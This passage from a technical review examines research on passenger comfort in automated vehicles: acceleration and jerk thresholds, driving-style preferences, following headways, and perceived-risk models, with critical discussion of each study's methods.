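Participants rated each pulse by magnitude estimation, comparing it with an average pulse that counted as 100. Afterwards, they assigned a number to each of seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible". The researchers used these numbers to convert all ratings to a common scale from 1 (excellent) to 7 (terrible), which also shows how acceptable each pulse was.

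Acceleration had by far the largest effect, and higher values increased discomfort for 22 of the 23 people. The researchers estimated the highest peak acceleration for each label, assuming a sinusoidal pulse with a jerk of 8 m/s³.

| Label | Forward pulse | Sideways pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Up to 0.28 m/s² | Up to 0.03 m/s² |
| Very good | Up to 0.56 m/s² | Up to 0.31 m/s² |
| Good | Up to 0.89 m/s² | Up to 0.64 m/s² |
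| So-so | Up to 1.23 m/s² | Up to 0.98 m/s² |
| Bad | Up to 1.89 m/s² | Up to 1.64 m/s² |
| Very bad | Up to 2.12 m/s² | Up to 1.87 m/s² |
| Terrible | Above 2.12 m/s² | Above 1.87 m/s² |

Thresholds were 0.10 m/s² lower for backward pulses than for forward ones, and 0.26 m/s² higher for triangular pulses than for sinusoidal ones. The values at the ends of the table are less certain, because no pulse peaked below 0.4 or above 2 m/s².

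De Winkel and colleagues suggest treating the top of the "so-so" band as the limit of acceptable acceleration. For forward pulses this is 1.23 m/s², well within Hoberock's range. For sideways pulses it is 0.98 m/s², which is fairly close to the 0.84 m/s² from Swedish trains and about a third of the UN limit for lane-keeping systems.

These thresholds may be too strict for passengers who can see the road. Some participants said that not knowing what was coming was uncomfortable in itself. This could partly explain why the General Motors raters found a deceleration of 2.6 m/s² comfortable, although they were also experts who had driven a lot.

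The researchers then fitted a formula to the ratings of the whole group. For a forward sinusoidal pulse, it is

discomfort score = constant + 2.297 × peak acceleration − 0.052 × peak jerk

Raising the peak acceleration from 0.4 to 2 m/s² adds about 3.7 points (1.6 × 2.297) to discomfort on the seven-point scale. Raising the peak jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³ subtracts about 0.7 points (14 × 0.052), so higher jerk made pulses slightly more comfortable on average. For sideways pulses, the acceleration coefficient is 2.987, so the same increase in acceleration adds about 4.8 points.

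Participants reacted to jerk in opposite ways, which the average does not show. Of the 18 people whose ratings were affected by jerk, 12 found higher-jerk pulses more comfortable and 6 found them less comfortable. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain the difference. Asked afterwards, some participants said that the sharpest pulses were too brief to be unpleasant, while others said that a stronger kick was worse.

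### Why higher jerk seemed more comfortable

In this experiment, pulses with higher jerk were also shorter. Each pulse was a complete cycle, with a push in one direction followed by an equal push in the other. The duration of a sinusoidal pulse is

duration = 2π × peak acceleration ÷ peak jerk

When peak acceleration is fixed, the only way to increase jerk is to shorten the pulse. The next table shows the size of this effect for a pulse that peaks at 0.4 m/s².

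| Peak jerk | Duration | Highest speed | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s³ | 2.5 s | 0.32 m/s | 40 cm |
| 4 m/s³ | 0.63 s | 0.08 m/s | 2.5 cm |
| 15 m/s³ | 0.17 s | 0.02 m/s | 0.2 cm |

The sharpest pulse moves the passenger only 2 mm, so people may well mind it less than one that moves them 40 cm. The result does not show that they would prefer a higher jerk in a movement of the same size.

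The ratings for the two pulse shapes also suggest that duration affects comfort. For the same peak acceleration and jerk, a sinusoidal pulse lasts 57% longer than a triangular one and reaches twice the speed. Twenty of the 23 people found the triangular pulses more comfortable.

Ordinary braking does not have this link between jerk and duration. If a car slows from 15 to 10 m/s with a peak deceleration of 2 m/s², it must brake for a few seconds whether the jerk is high or low. The simulator could not reproduce this because its platform could move only about half a metre from the centre. Even a sinusoidal pulse with a peak of 2 m/s² and a jerk of 8 m/s³ would have needed 0.79 m. The experiment therefore lacked strong accelerations with low jerk, which a planner would produce if it braked firmly but smoothly.

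De Winkel and colleagues acknowledge that higher jerk may still make passengers less comfortable. They did not test the very abrupt changes that occur in hard braking, and they recommend considering both jerk and duration.

Some jerk may help passengers by prompting them to brace. Hoberock describes an experiment from the 1930s in which Hirshfeld tested how well people kept their balance while standing in a small car on a track. In each test, the car's acceleration increased at a constant rate. When it reached 1.5 m/s², people were still balanced in 42% of the tests with the lowest jerk and 70% of those with the highest, about 2 m/s³. Hirshfeld suggested that people noticed the sharper start sooner and adjusted their posture more strongly.

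The benefit disappeared at higher jerk. In starts with a jerk of at least 3 m/s³, nobody kept their balance at an acceleration of 1.1 m/s². These comparisons are rough because different people took part in different tests, and seated passengers have much less need to brace. But they show that the effect of jerk can change direction, which a formula with a single jerk coefficient cannot represent.

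### How well existing models fit the pulses

De Winkel and colleagues also tested whether existing models could predict the ratings. They fitted each model separately to each participant's ratings and measured the fit by adjusted R², the share of the variation in ratings that a model accounts for, corrected for its number of inputs.

| Model | What it calculates from the motion | Median adjusted R² |
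|---|---|---|
| ISO vibration method | Average of the frequency-weighted acceleration (r.m.s.) | 0.24 |
| ISO shock method | Largest accelerations of a simulated spine | 0.61 |
| Perception model | Strongest motion sensed through the inner ear | 0.64 |
| The researchers' own regression | Peak acceleration and jerk, direction and pulse shape | 0.75 |

The vibration method fitted worst, probably because its filtering and averaging obscure the peak acceleration. Its results correlated with the peak at only 0.49, compared with 0.93 for the shock method and 0.98 for the perception model. The fit also varied greatly between people. For a quarter of them, the vibration method explained 1% of the variation or less.

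ISO designed the shock method to assess the risk of spinal injury, not comfort. It first estimates how the spine would move, then combines the peaks of that motion:

dose = (sum of each peak⁶)^(1/6)

Because of the sixth power, the dose depends mostly on the largest peak. Adding a second peak half as large as the first raises the dose by only 0.3%. The method's good fit is therefore mainly further evidence that peak acceleration matters.

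Neither the perception model nor the shock method accounts for the greater discomfort of sideways pulses, which may partly explain why the researchers' own regression fitted better. That regression also had more coefficients to adjust, and it applies only to the two pulse shapes in the experiment. A planner needs a measure that works for any movement, so simple peak acceleration may be more useful despite its poorer fit.

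### Jerk in real vehicles

Some studies in real vehicles have found that jerk makes passengers less comfortable. In *How Driving Style affect Bus & Metro Passengers’ Assessments of Comfort*, Kottenhoff and Sundström interviewed bus and metro passengers, who complained most about heavy jerks when stopping and about uneven speed. In an experiment with different driving styles, strong jerks, heavy braking, harsh cornering and uneven speed all significantly lowered comfort ratings.

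Kottenhoff and Sundström found that the rate of change of acceleration alone did not correctly describe the jerks that bothered passengers. They therefore filtered the data, applied thresholds, and designed their jerk indicator to match the ratings as closely as possible. Its fit to those ratings is partly a result of this design, and they recommend further tests to validate it.

The jerk at the end of a stop is also very different from a short pulse in a simulator. If a bus brakes at 1.5 m/s² until it stops, the deceleration drops to zero almost at once, and passengers bracing against the braking lurch backwards. A planner can avoid this by easing off the brakes just before the vehicle stops, without changing the peak deceleration.

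Wang and colleagues found much weaker evidence for an effect of jerk in a car. A trained driver took 36 people around a test track, three at a time. The car accelerated to 60 km/h, braked from that speed to a stop, and turned at 20 to 40 km/h. After each manoeuvre, passengers pressed a button to report whether it had been uncomfortable, giving 1,296 ratings. Higher acceleration was associated with more discomfort in all three types of manoeuvre. Jerk was associated with discomfort only when the car was speeding up, and this association was not statistically significant after controlling for acceleration.

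They also trained a neural network to predict whether a passenger would report discomfort. It was correct 75% of the time when given acceleration, 69% when given jerk, and 79% when given both, compared with about 50% for guessing. The gain from adding jerk is about 8 of the 207 test ratings, so it could be due to chance. Including each passenger's sex and susceptibility to motion sickness raised the accuracy to 84%.

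These results are to be expected if harder acceleration is usually also more abrupt. Jerk would then predict discomfort fairly well on its own, even if passengers were reacting only to the acceleration. A study that reports just the correlation between jerk and discomfort cannot rule this out.

The duration of the manoeuvre was also associated with discomfort during braking, but this does not answer the question about duration raised by the simulator experiment. Every braking run went from 60 km/h to a standstill, so a shorter run necessarily had a higher average deceleration.

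The simulator and road results may therefore conflict less than they seem to. Jerk appears to matter little when a pulse lasts only a fraction of a second, and it is hard to separate from acceleration in ordinary driving. Jerk may matter more when the force changes suddenly after passengers have adjusted to it, as at the end of a stop. To test this, researchers could keep the starting speed and peak deceleration the same and vary only how abruptly the braking begins and ends.

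Another possible explanation for the mixed results is that the same manoeuvre moves people's bodies by different amounts. Xu and colleagues attached phones to the upper backs of passengers in a track experiment with 60 people aged 21 to 28. They then compared passengers who had found a manoeuvre uncomfortable with passengers of the same sex and similar susceptibility to motion sickness who had experienced the same manoeuvre without discomfort. The uncomfortable passenger's upper body tipped forwards or backwards 67% faster when the car accelerated, 31% faster when it braked, and 120% faster when it braked and then immediately accelerated.

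Xu and colleagues' comparison does not establish their conclusion that unstable posture causes discomfort, because passengers who already feel unwell may hold themselves less steadily. In a regression for acceleration from a standstill, variation in the speed of tipping had a weight of 0.78, compared with 0.43 for the passenger's forward acceleration. These weights are comparable only if both inputs are on the same scale. The study did not test the car's jerk, so it can't show whether abrupt driving caused the extra movement.

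Even so, body movement could plausibly account for some of the differences between passengers. Papaioannou and colleagues note that the head can move quite differently from the vehicle, depending on the seat and the person's posture and physical characteristics. A car's acceleration record includes none of this, so a more supportive seat or a warning before braking might improve comfort without changing the car's peak acceleration or jerk.

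## Driving style and how natural the ride feels

A car could keep every manoeuvre within its limits and still drive in a way passengers dislike, because they experience the drive as a whole. Driving style is a vehicle's pattern of speeds, accelerations, distances and timing in ordinary traffic. Researchers usually place styles on a range from defensive, with gentle manoeuvres and large gaps, to aggressive. Many also expect a human-like style to feel natural and therefore comfortable, because passengers can more easily guess what the car will do next.

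In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and colleagues examined which features of a driving style affect comfort and whether passengers are more comfortable when the car drives as they do.

### Three styles on one road

Twenty-four people aged 20 to 49 rode in a moving simulator along a copy of a British road about six miles long. The researchers divided the road into 24 sections with different bends, speed limits and surroundings. The car drove itself in three styles. Two were recordings of real people's driving, one defensive and one aggressive, each chosen as typical of a group of similar drivers. The third came from a machine-learning program trained on the driving of ten other people. It stayed close to the middle of the lane, whereas people tend to cut bends. It also looked only one second ahead, so the ride may have felt jerky.

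In each section, a recorded voice told participants to rate the ride from −5 to +5. They rated comfort on one visit and naturalness on the other, and also drove the route themselves. The instructions defined a comfortable style as one that causes no uneasiness or discomfort, which is the narrower of the two definitions of comfort. They defined a natural style as the one closest to the participant's own driving.

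In their interview study of older passengers, Peng and colleagues summarize the experiment and report that the defensive recording was the most comfortable of the three styles.

### Which motions affected the ratings

To find out why, Peng and colleagues took the highest absolute value of eight measures in each section. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some people giving higher ratings than others and for some styles being more popular overall:

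rating = constant + sum of (coefficient × measure) + person's offset + style's offset + error

The measures are standardised, so each coefficient is the number of points the rating changes when a measure rises by one standard deviation. A dash in the table means the effect was not statistically significant.

| Highest value in the section | Effect on comfort | Effect on naturalness |
|---|---|---|
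| Sideways acceleration | −0.93 | −0.81 |
| Yaw acceleration (how fast the yaw rate changes) | −0.57 | −0.47 |
| Yaw rate | +0.37 | +0.40 |
| Yaw angle (how far the car has turned) | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| Forward or backward jerk | +0.34 | – |
| Forward or backward acceleration | – | – |
| Speed | – | – |
| Position across the road | – | – |

Sideways and turning motion clearly mattered more than speeding up and slowing down. This partly reflects the route, which had many bends but no sudden braking and no interaction with other traffic. On a motorway with queues, speeding up and slowing down could easily matter more.

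The positive effect of yaw rate does not necessarily mean that passengers enjoy being turned quickly. In a steady bend, sideways acceleration equals speed times yaw rate, so at a given sideways acceleration, a higher yaw rate means a slower car on a tighter bend. Peng and colleagues attribute the positive effect of yaw angle to passengers liking cars that cut bends as people do, but some of it may come from the bends themselves, because the road largely determines how far a car has to turn.

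The positive effect of jerk resembles the simulator result of de Winkel and colleagues. Peng and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that brief jerks are harmless, but they did not measure how long the jerks lasted. Slowing down before a bend also produces jerk, and passengers may have been glad to feel the car slow down.

Together, the eight measures accounted for only 11% of the variation in comfort ratings. Adding offsets for each person and driving style raised this to 47%, leaving more than half unexplained. The published variances imply that about 20% of the variation came from differences between people and about 16% from differences between styles that the peak values missed. The 16% figure is rough because there were only three styles, and it may include the effects of motion that better measures would capture, such as frequent small changes of speed.

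### Similarity to the passenger's own driving

Peng and colleagues next compared each automated drive with the participant's own. They matched the two recordings by location, so that each pair of values came from the same point on the road, and calculated the Euclidean distance:

distance = √[sum of (automated value − manual value)²]

Suppose the automated car passes three points at 14, 12 and 13 m/s, and the passenger passed them at 15, 15 and 13 m/s when driving. The distance in speed is √(1² + 3² + 0²), or about 3.2 m/s. The researchers calculated a separate distance for each measure and put six of these distances into a second model. In the next table, a negative number means ratings fell as the car's driving became less like the passenger's.

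| Difference from the passenger's driving | Effect on comfort | Effect on naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | −0.46 | −0.75 |
| Forward or backward jerk | −0.36 | −0.46 |
| Yaw angle | −0.46 | −0.37 |
| Position across the road | – | – |
| Sideways acceleration | – | – |
| Sideways jerk | +0.56 | +0.40 |

Similarity helped for speed, forward or backward jerk, and yaw angle. The paper's abstract also lists position across the road, but its effect was not significant for either rating.

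Passengers preferred a car whose sideways jerk differed from that of their own driving. The distance measure squares this difference, so it doesn't show whether the car had more jerk or less. Participants may have steered the simulator rather roughly and been happier when the car was smoother. Similarly, a car that drove 2 m/s faster than the passenger did gets the same distance as one that drove 2 m/s slower, although a nervous passenger would hardly consider them equal.

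The six distances accounted for 4% of the variation in comfort and 10% of the variation in naturalness. The 10% is surprisingly low, given that participants were told to judge naturalness by how closely the car matched their own driving.

### Features of a comfortable manoeuvre

In Peng and colleagues' experiment, sideways acceleration, yaw rate and speed changed together from bend to bend. In the doctoral thesis *Comfort in Automated Driving*, Bellem (2017) took a more controlled approach by varying single manoeuvres.

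Bellem first looked for measures that distinguish one driving style from another. In the 2016 study whose definition of comfort appears at the start of this reference, 24 people drove in prescribed styles on a motorway or on urban and rural roads. The useful measures included headway, and acceleration and jerk in both directions. Their values varied between manoeuvres, so Bellem recommends analysing each type of manoeuvre separately.

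In a second experiment, 72 people rated automated lane changes and braking, either in a real car on a test track or in a moving simulator that reproduced sideways acceleration at full or half strength. Acceleration was a key influence on comfort, but not the only one. People rated lane changes as less comfortable in the simulator than on the track when the acceleration was at full strength, but the ratings matched at half strength. One suggested reason is that people underestimate their speed in a virtual scene, which makes the real force seem too strong. A comfort limit derived from a simulator could therefore be too strict for a real car.

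Bellem, Thiel and colleagues (2018), in *Comfort in automated driving*, then compared three versions each of a lane change, an acceleration and a deceleration, again with 72 people in a simulator. The preferred features differed by manoeuvre:

- For speeding up, people preferred low acceleration and jerk, with the push building up and fading symmetrically.
- For lane changes, they also preferred low acceleration, but wanted to feel the movement early.
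- For braking, they liked the version modelled on human drivers least, and preferred two artificial ones.

Minimising motion is not always best, because passengers want early feedback. A lane change that begins too gently to notice could leave them wondering whether the car has reacted to the slower vehicle ahead.

Personality had no effect on which version people preferred, and self-reported driving style had only a marginal effect. According to Bellem's thesis, people with certain personalities also seemed less particular about how the car drove.

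### Braking like a chauffeur

Ordinary drivers may be the wrong people for automated vehicles to copy, because they usually brake for their own comfort and can prepare for it. For *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024) instead recorded a professional chauffeur, who typically released the accelerator and let the car coast for about two seconds before pressing the brake.

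The researchers built two profiles on this pattern and compared them with a conventional one-step profile, similar to those in current driver-assistance systems.

| | One-step | Gentle two-step | Firm two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jerk | 0.6 m/s³ | 1.0 m/s³ | 1.0 m/s³ |
| Coasting phase | None | 2 s at 0.5 m/s² | 2 s at 0.5 m/s² |
| Second jerk | None | 0.3 m/s³ | 0.6 m/s³ |
| Peak deceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
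| Time to reach the peak | 1.7 s | 4.2 s | 4.2 s |

Thirty-six people aged 19 to 63 sat in the driver's seat of an automated Volkswagen Golf on a closed track. The car slowed for two bends, a speed limit sign and a stop sign. Participants experienced each deceleration profile once while watching the road and once while playing a smartphone game, and rated every deceleration from 1 (uncomfortable) to 7 (comfortable).

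The average rating was above 6 for every profile in every situation, and the differences between profiles narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). With ratings so close to the top of the scale, the experiment had little chance of finding a difference. The ratings do suggest that all three profiles are acceptable, at least on an empty track.

Participants distinguished between the profiles more clearly when they ranked them. They ranked the gentle two-step profile first significantly more often than the firm one, both with and without the game. It also got more first places than the one-step profile, but this difference could easily be due to chance. In interviews, people called the gentle profile calm, and some described the firm one as sporty, jerky or unsafe.

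The gentle profile may have been popular because of its slow second phase or the earlier start of braking, which some participants noticed and liked. Horn and colleagues partly credit a lower initial jerk, but their own specifications contradict this, because both two-step profiles begin with a jerk of 1.0 m/s³ and the one-step profile with only 0.6 m/s³. The passengers' ranking matches neither a score based on peak jerk, which would put the one-step profile clearly ahead, nor one based on peak deceleration, which would rate it equal to the gentle profile.

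The situation had a clearer effect than the profile. Ratings averaged 6.6 at the stop sign, compared with 6.3 to 6.4 in the other three situations. Some people said they wanted a brisk stop there so they could drive on sooner. The game had no significant effect on comfort, although half of the 34 people in the analysis said it distracted them so much that they hardly noticed the car's movements.

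### Whether the car should drive like its passenger

If people like a familiar driving style, an engineer could record how customers drive and have the car imitate them. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students. The students first drove through a simulated town and along an expressway. In a later session they rode in four automated drives that reproduced their own driving, another student's driving, an aggressive style and a defensive style. None of the students knew that one of the drives was their own, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to disguise it.

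The researchers compared the styles using a defensiveness score for each task, which averaged standardised measures such as headway, braking distance and speed in turns. Larger gaps and lower speeds counted as more defensive. On average, people preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own.

The same people usually believed they had chosen their own style. In each task, 80 to 93% preferred the drive they thought was most like their own driving, but 46 to 67% did not recognise which drive was theirs. The defensiveness of the style people preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, which in turn had a correlation of only 0.40 with that of their actual style. One participant complained that a car had left more room than they would have, although it was copying their own driving.

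Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But participants judged both preference and similarity to their own driving in the same interview, so they may instead have decided which drive they liked and then assumed that, because it was good, it was like their own.

The evidence that people prefer defensive driving is less firm than it sounds. Six of the 15 people never preferred a style other than their own. The statistical test treated about 60 choices as independent, although each person made several, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The simulator did not move, so nobody felt the force of an aggressive turn. The preference was statistically significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one task with a slow car ahead, people on average chose a more aggressive style than their own.

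Preferences also differ by age. In an experiment by Hartwich and others (2018), cited in Peng and colleagues' interview study, drivers aged 25 to 35 were more comfortable with a familiar style, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred an unfamiliar style that was faster than their own. Older people may drive slowly to compensate for slower reactions, so a car that copied their style would keep a precaution they don't need when it is driving.

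More recent evidence is closer to the findings of Basu and colleagues. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) describes a German experiment that compared four driving styles on rural roads in a high-fidelity simulator, under two weather conditions. Participants did not prefer the style that imitated their own driving, and tended to favour a more passive one. Peng and colleagues, who cite this work under the name of Haselberger in their interview study, add that people were more comfortable when the car cut bends less, accelerated less and reacted more visibly to oncoming traffic. This seems to conflict with the idea that passengers like a car to cut bends as people do. The reason may be that passengers have to trust the car to cut a bend only when the road is clear, which a driver can see for themselves.

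On balance, the evidence is against simply copying the passenger's driving style. A calmer style is probably a better starting point, but the older drivers are a clear exception. It is hard to say how calm the car should be, because researchers create "defensive" styles in different ways. Basu and colleagues demonstrated theirs themselves, while the one in the Leeds simulator came from a recording of a typical cautious driver.

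If people often fail to recognise their own driving, their answers about how closely the car's driving resembles it will partly reflect how they like to see themselves. This may be why actual similarity accounted for so little of the variation in naturalness ratings.

### Why an average limit suits few passengers

In the model by Peng and colleagues, individual passengers' offsets from the average comfort rating had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If an engineer limits sideways acceleration to a level at which the average rating is +2, about one passenger in six would typically rate the same driving below +0.8 and another one in six above +3.2, assuming the offsets are normally distributed.

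To raise a passenger's rating from +0.8 to +2, the planner would have to reduce the peak sideways acceleration by about 1.3 standard deviations (1.2 ÷ 0.93). The car would then take bends more slowly for everyone, including people who were already content. Some of the spread may only reflect different ways of using the scale. But the model assumes everyone is equally sensitive to sideways acceleration, so it may also hide real differences.

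The limit would also need to vary with the circumstances. In the German experiment, the weather and oncoming traffic substantially affected comfort. The task mattered to the students in the study by Basu and colleagues, and so did the stop sign on the test track. A planner could adjust for most of these conditions because it can detect them.

Predicting what an individual wants is harder. Horn and colleagues found no link between comfort and age, gender, susceptibility to motion sickness or experience with driver assistance. They take this as a sign that preferences are highly individual, but almost everyone gave a 6 or a 7, which left little variation for any trait to explain. Beggiato and colleagues did find more discomfort among people who drive defensively themselves, in the simulator study that they repeated after a year.

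Beggiato and colleagues recommend letting passengers select a driving style or having the car adapt when it detects discomfort. Selection seems more practical for now because bodily signals are poor at identifying discomfort in individuals. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, cite earlier work in which people settled on stable preferences when they had intuitive controls for adjusting the style. With such controls, passengers would only need to judge whether they liked the ride, without knowing their own driving style.

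## Headway, time to collision and felt safety

A car can brake, accelerate and steer gently and still frighten its passengers by getting too close to something. In the truck approach described earlier, participants usually reported discomfort even though the simulator did not move. The car's acceleration and jerk would have looked harmless until it started to brake, but Beggiato and colleagues report that its time to collision fell to 1.1 s.

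Engineers therefore need proxemic measures as well as kinematic ones. A gap in metres is a poor measure because 15 m is ample in a car park but frightening on a motorway. Headway, the gap divided by the car's speed, corrects for this. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, but the one behind starts braking later. The gap shrinks by the speed times the delay, so the headway is the longest delay that still avoids a collision.

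### When following starts to feel uncomfortable

*That's close enough* (Lewis-Evans, de Waard and Brookhuis, 2010) describes an experiment in which 40 people followed a car along a simulated city street at 50 km/h. The simulator controlled speed and distance, and participants only steered. They drove for about three minutes at each of eight headways from 0.5 to 4.0 s, then rated risk, difficulty, effort and comfort on seven-point scales. The ratings hardly changed between 4.0 and 2.0 s but worsened as the headway fell below 2.0 s. Driving experience made no difference.

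In *The influence of time headway on subjective driver states*, Siebert, Oehl and Pfister (2014) tested the same headways with 33 students at 50, 100 and 150 km/h. They calculated how much of the variation in comfort ratings was explained by headway, separately for long and short headways.

| Speed | Headways of 2.5 to 4.0 s | Headways of 0.5 to 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1% | 46% |
| 100 km/h | 2% | 52% |
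| 150 km/h | 1% | 39% |

On another scale, participants on average rated 1.0 s as unpleasant and 0.5 s as dangerous at all three speeds.

Both experiments show that very short headways are uncomfortable and that increasing the headway beyond about 2 s adds little comfort. They are weaker evidence for a sharp threshold, because a smooth curve would give much the same pattern. For example, if discomfort were proportional to 1 ÷ headway, it would rise by 0.15 units between 4.0 and 2.5 s, but by 1.5 units between 2.0 and 0.5 s. Small differences at long headways could also disappear because ratings cannot go below 1.

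The shape of the curve is relevant to two theories of driving. According to zero-risk theory, drivers normally feel no risk and react only when a safety margin becomes too small. Risk homeostasis theory holds that they always feel some risk and try to keep it at a target level. Siebert and colleagues see their results as support for zero-risk theory, since 18 to 24 of the 33 participants, depending on speed, reported no risk at 4.0 s. However, the other 9 to 15 reported some risk.

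*The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following* (Siebert, Oehl and colleagues, 2017) reports a later experiment that measured each person's threshold more precisely. The time gap grew or shrank in steps of 0.5 s and then 0.1 s. Eighteen participants said when it started or stopped feeling risky, and 20 others said when it started or stopped feeling comfortable. The average threshold was 1.8 to 1.9 s for risk and about 1.7 s for comfort, and speed made no significant difference to either. Measured as distance, the average risk threshold rose from 26 m at 50 km/h to 76 m at 150 km/h, so time headway describes people's preferences much better than distance does.

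This method assumes that thresholds exist. A participant whose discomfort grew smoothly would still have to pick a moment to speak up. Training may also explain why the thresholds were so constant. German driving schools teach learners to leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, or 1.8 s. At the three speeds, the rule gives gaps of 25, 50 and 75 m, close to the average risk thresholds of 26, 54 and 76 m. Participants may have been judging whether the gap broke the rule rather than how it felt.

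Thresholds varied considerably between people, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.7 s. Someone with a long threshold at one speed usually had a long one at the others (correlations of about 0.83). A single headway setting could therefore suit a given passenger at every speed, but it could not suit all passengers. People's thresholds were also similar when they controlled the car themselves, so a car might be able to estimate a suitable minimum from its owner's driving. It would have to distinguish this minimum from the owner's usual headway, because participants in the 2014 study chose average headways of 3 to 4 s when asked to follow as they would in real life.

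The exact values may not apply on real roads, where drivers tend to follow more closely than in simulators. Most participants also sat in the driver's seat. *Development and evaluation of passenger assistance system concepts to reduce passenger discomfort* tested nine people as passengers in a simulator. During steady following, short headways caused medium discomfort and long ones caused little. When the car braked, short headways caused strong discomfort, significantly more than long ones. This suggests that short headways also bother passengers, but nine people are too few to locate a threshold.

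### Trucks four metres apart

Trucks can save fuel by driving much closer together than this. *Biosignal Analysis to Assess Mental Stress in Automatic Driving of Trucks* (Zheng, Yamabe and colleagues, 2015) cites reductions in air resistance of about 8% at a gap of 12 m and 17% at 4 m. To find out how such gaps feel, the researchers had ten men follow a truck at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) in a moving simulator. After each run, the men rated ride comfort from 1 (discomfort) to 5 (comfort). The researchers also recorded sweating on the palm and activity in a jaw muscle, and converted both into stress scores. The table adds the headways, calculated from the speed.

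| Gap | Headway | Who controlled the truck | Mean comfort | Stress score from sweating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 25 m | 1.1 s | Participant | 3.8 | 0.71 |
| 12 m | 0.54 s | Automation | 2.8 | 0.85 |
| 8 m | 0.36 s | Automation | 1.9 | 1.21 |
| 4 m | 0.18 s | Automation | 1.3 | 2.26 |

The fall in comfort from 3.8 to 2.8 may have little to do with the gap, because participants drove the truck themselves in the 25 m condition and always did so first. The three automated conditions came in random order and differed only in the gap, so the fall from 2.8 to 1.3 is better evidence that the gap affects comfort. But the sample was small, and the statistical analysis appears to count each man's two sessions as two people.

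In every run, the truck ahead also slowed without warning from 80 to 30 km/h. Stress scores were much higher while the gap was changing than while it was constant (for sweating, 1.79 against 0.73). Each comfort rating covered the whole run, so it cannot show how uncomfortable steady driving at 4 m would have been without the braking.

Even the longest headway was well below the thresholds from the car experiments, yet the men rated it close to "a little comfort". Being in control may explain the difference, but a headway of 2 s is still not a universal limit of comfort.

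### Time to collision and the growing image

Headway does not depend on the speed of the vehicle ahead. In all the car-following experiments above, both cars travelled at the same speed, so they could not show how closing speed affects comfort. Time to collision includes it, and passengers may be able to sense this quantity directly. When a vehicle of a given width is far away, the angle it covers in the passenger's view is approximately

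angle = width ÷ gap

As the gap shrinks, the angle grows. Its growth rate relative to its current size is

growth rate ÷ angle = closing speed ÷ gap = 1 ÷ time to collision

If the time to collision is 6 s, the image of the vehicle ahead is growing by about 17% per second, whatever the vehicle's width. This effect, called looming, is why researchers often use the inverse of time to collision as an indicator of perceived risk. The inverse is also easier to calculate with, since it is zero when the gap is constant, whereas time to collision is undefined.

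A simple model can combine both measures:

perceived risk = a ÷ headway + b ÷ time to collision

The weights a and b come from fitting the formula to ratings. The first term reflects how little time there would be to react if the vehicle ahead braked, and the second reflects how quickly the gap is already closing. He, Happee and Wang (2023) point out in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* that models of this kind cover only one direction and that researchers have tested them mainly in car following. Such models cannot represent the risk from a lorry drifting towards the car from the next lane.

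### The driver's risk field

Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink addressed this limitation with the driver's risk field, which assigns a risk value to every point on the road ahead. They based it on a simulator experiment in which people drove at 25 m/s (90 km/h). An obstacle suddenly appeared at one of 77 positions, and participants had to steer around it and give a number for how much steering effort it required. He and colleagues give the formula for a straight road:

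risk = sum of (probability × severity) over the road ahead

probability = h × exp[−y² ÷ (2σ²)]

h = s × (x − v × t)²

σ = m × x + c

Here x is the distance ahead of the car, y the distance to the side, v the car's speed and t how many seconds ahead the driver looks. The height of the field, h, shrinks with distance and reaches zero at v × t, so the field is longer when the car is faster. Its width, σ, grows with distance. The constants s, m and c are fitted to data. Severity has a fixed value wherever there is an obstacle and is zero elsewhere, so the sum includes only the part of the field that the obstacle covers. The "probability" can exceed 1, so it is a fitted weight rather than a true probability.

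With the values He and colleagues fitted to this experiment, σ is about 1.1 m at a distance of 50 m, so a point 2 m to the side counts about a fifth as much as a point straight ahead. The field accounts for sideways distance but leaves out the speed and braking of other vehicles.

### The difficulty of avoiding a collision

He, Happee and Wang based their own model on a theory that people judge risk by how difficult the driving task is. They define difficulty as the change in velocity the car would need to avoid a collision. Velocity here means speed and direction together, so the change can involve braking, steering or both. The calculation has four steps:

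1. Estimate each vehicle's velocity as a driver would perceive it. This is the actual velocity, plus the effect of current acceleration over a short time, plus an imagined velocity towards the other vehicle. The imagined part allows for surprises such as sudden braking or imprecise steering.
2. Find all the velocities at which the passenger's car would not be on a collision course. Two vehicles are on a collision course if they are getting closer and each stays in the same direction as seen from the other.
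3. Calculate the smallest change that would take the car from its perceived velocity to one of these safe velocities.
4. Multiply the result by a weight that increases with speed, because faster crashes are more severe.

The formula is

perceived risk = smallest velocity change × (own speed ÷ reference speed)^α

The exponent α is also fitted. The result is in metres per second, and the researchers rescale it to a range of 0 to 10 so they can compare it with ratings.

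Suppose a car travels at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), 50 m behind another car, so its headway is 3 s. In the first situation, the car ahead is also travelling at 60 km/h. In the second, it is travelling at 30 km/h, so the time to collision is 6 s. Both cars are 1.8 m wide.

To avoid a collision in the second situation, the car could slow down by 8.3 m/s. It could also move 1.8 m sideways within the 6 s, which takes a sideways speed of 1.8 ÷ 6 = 0.3 m/s. The model uses the smaller velocity change, 0.3 m/s. The next table also shows the result if the imagined velocities add an illustrative 2 m/s to the closing speed. The combined formula uses weights of 1.

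| | Car ahead at 60 km/h | Car ahead at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Headway | 3 s | 3 s |
| 1 ÷ time to collision | 0 | 0.17 per second |
| Headway and time to collision combined | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Driver's risk field | Same in both | Same in both |
| Smallest velocity change, actual speeds | 0 | 0.30 m/s |
| Smallest velocity change, with imagined velocities | 0.07 m/s | 0.37 m/s |

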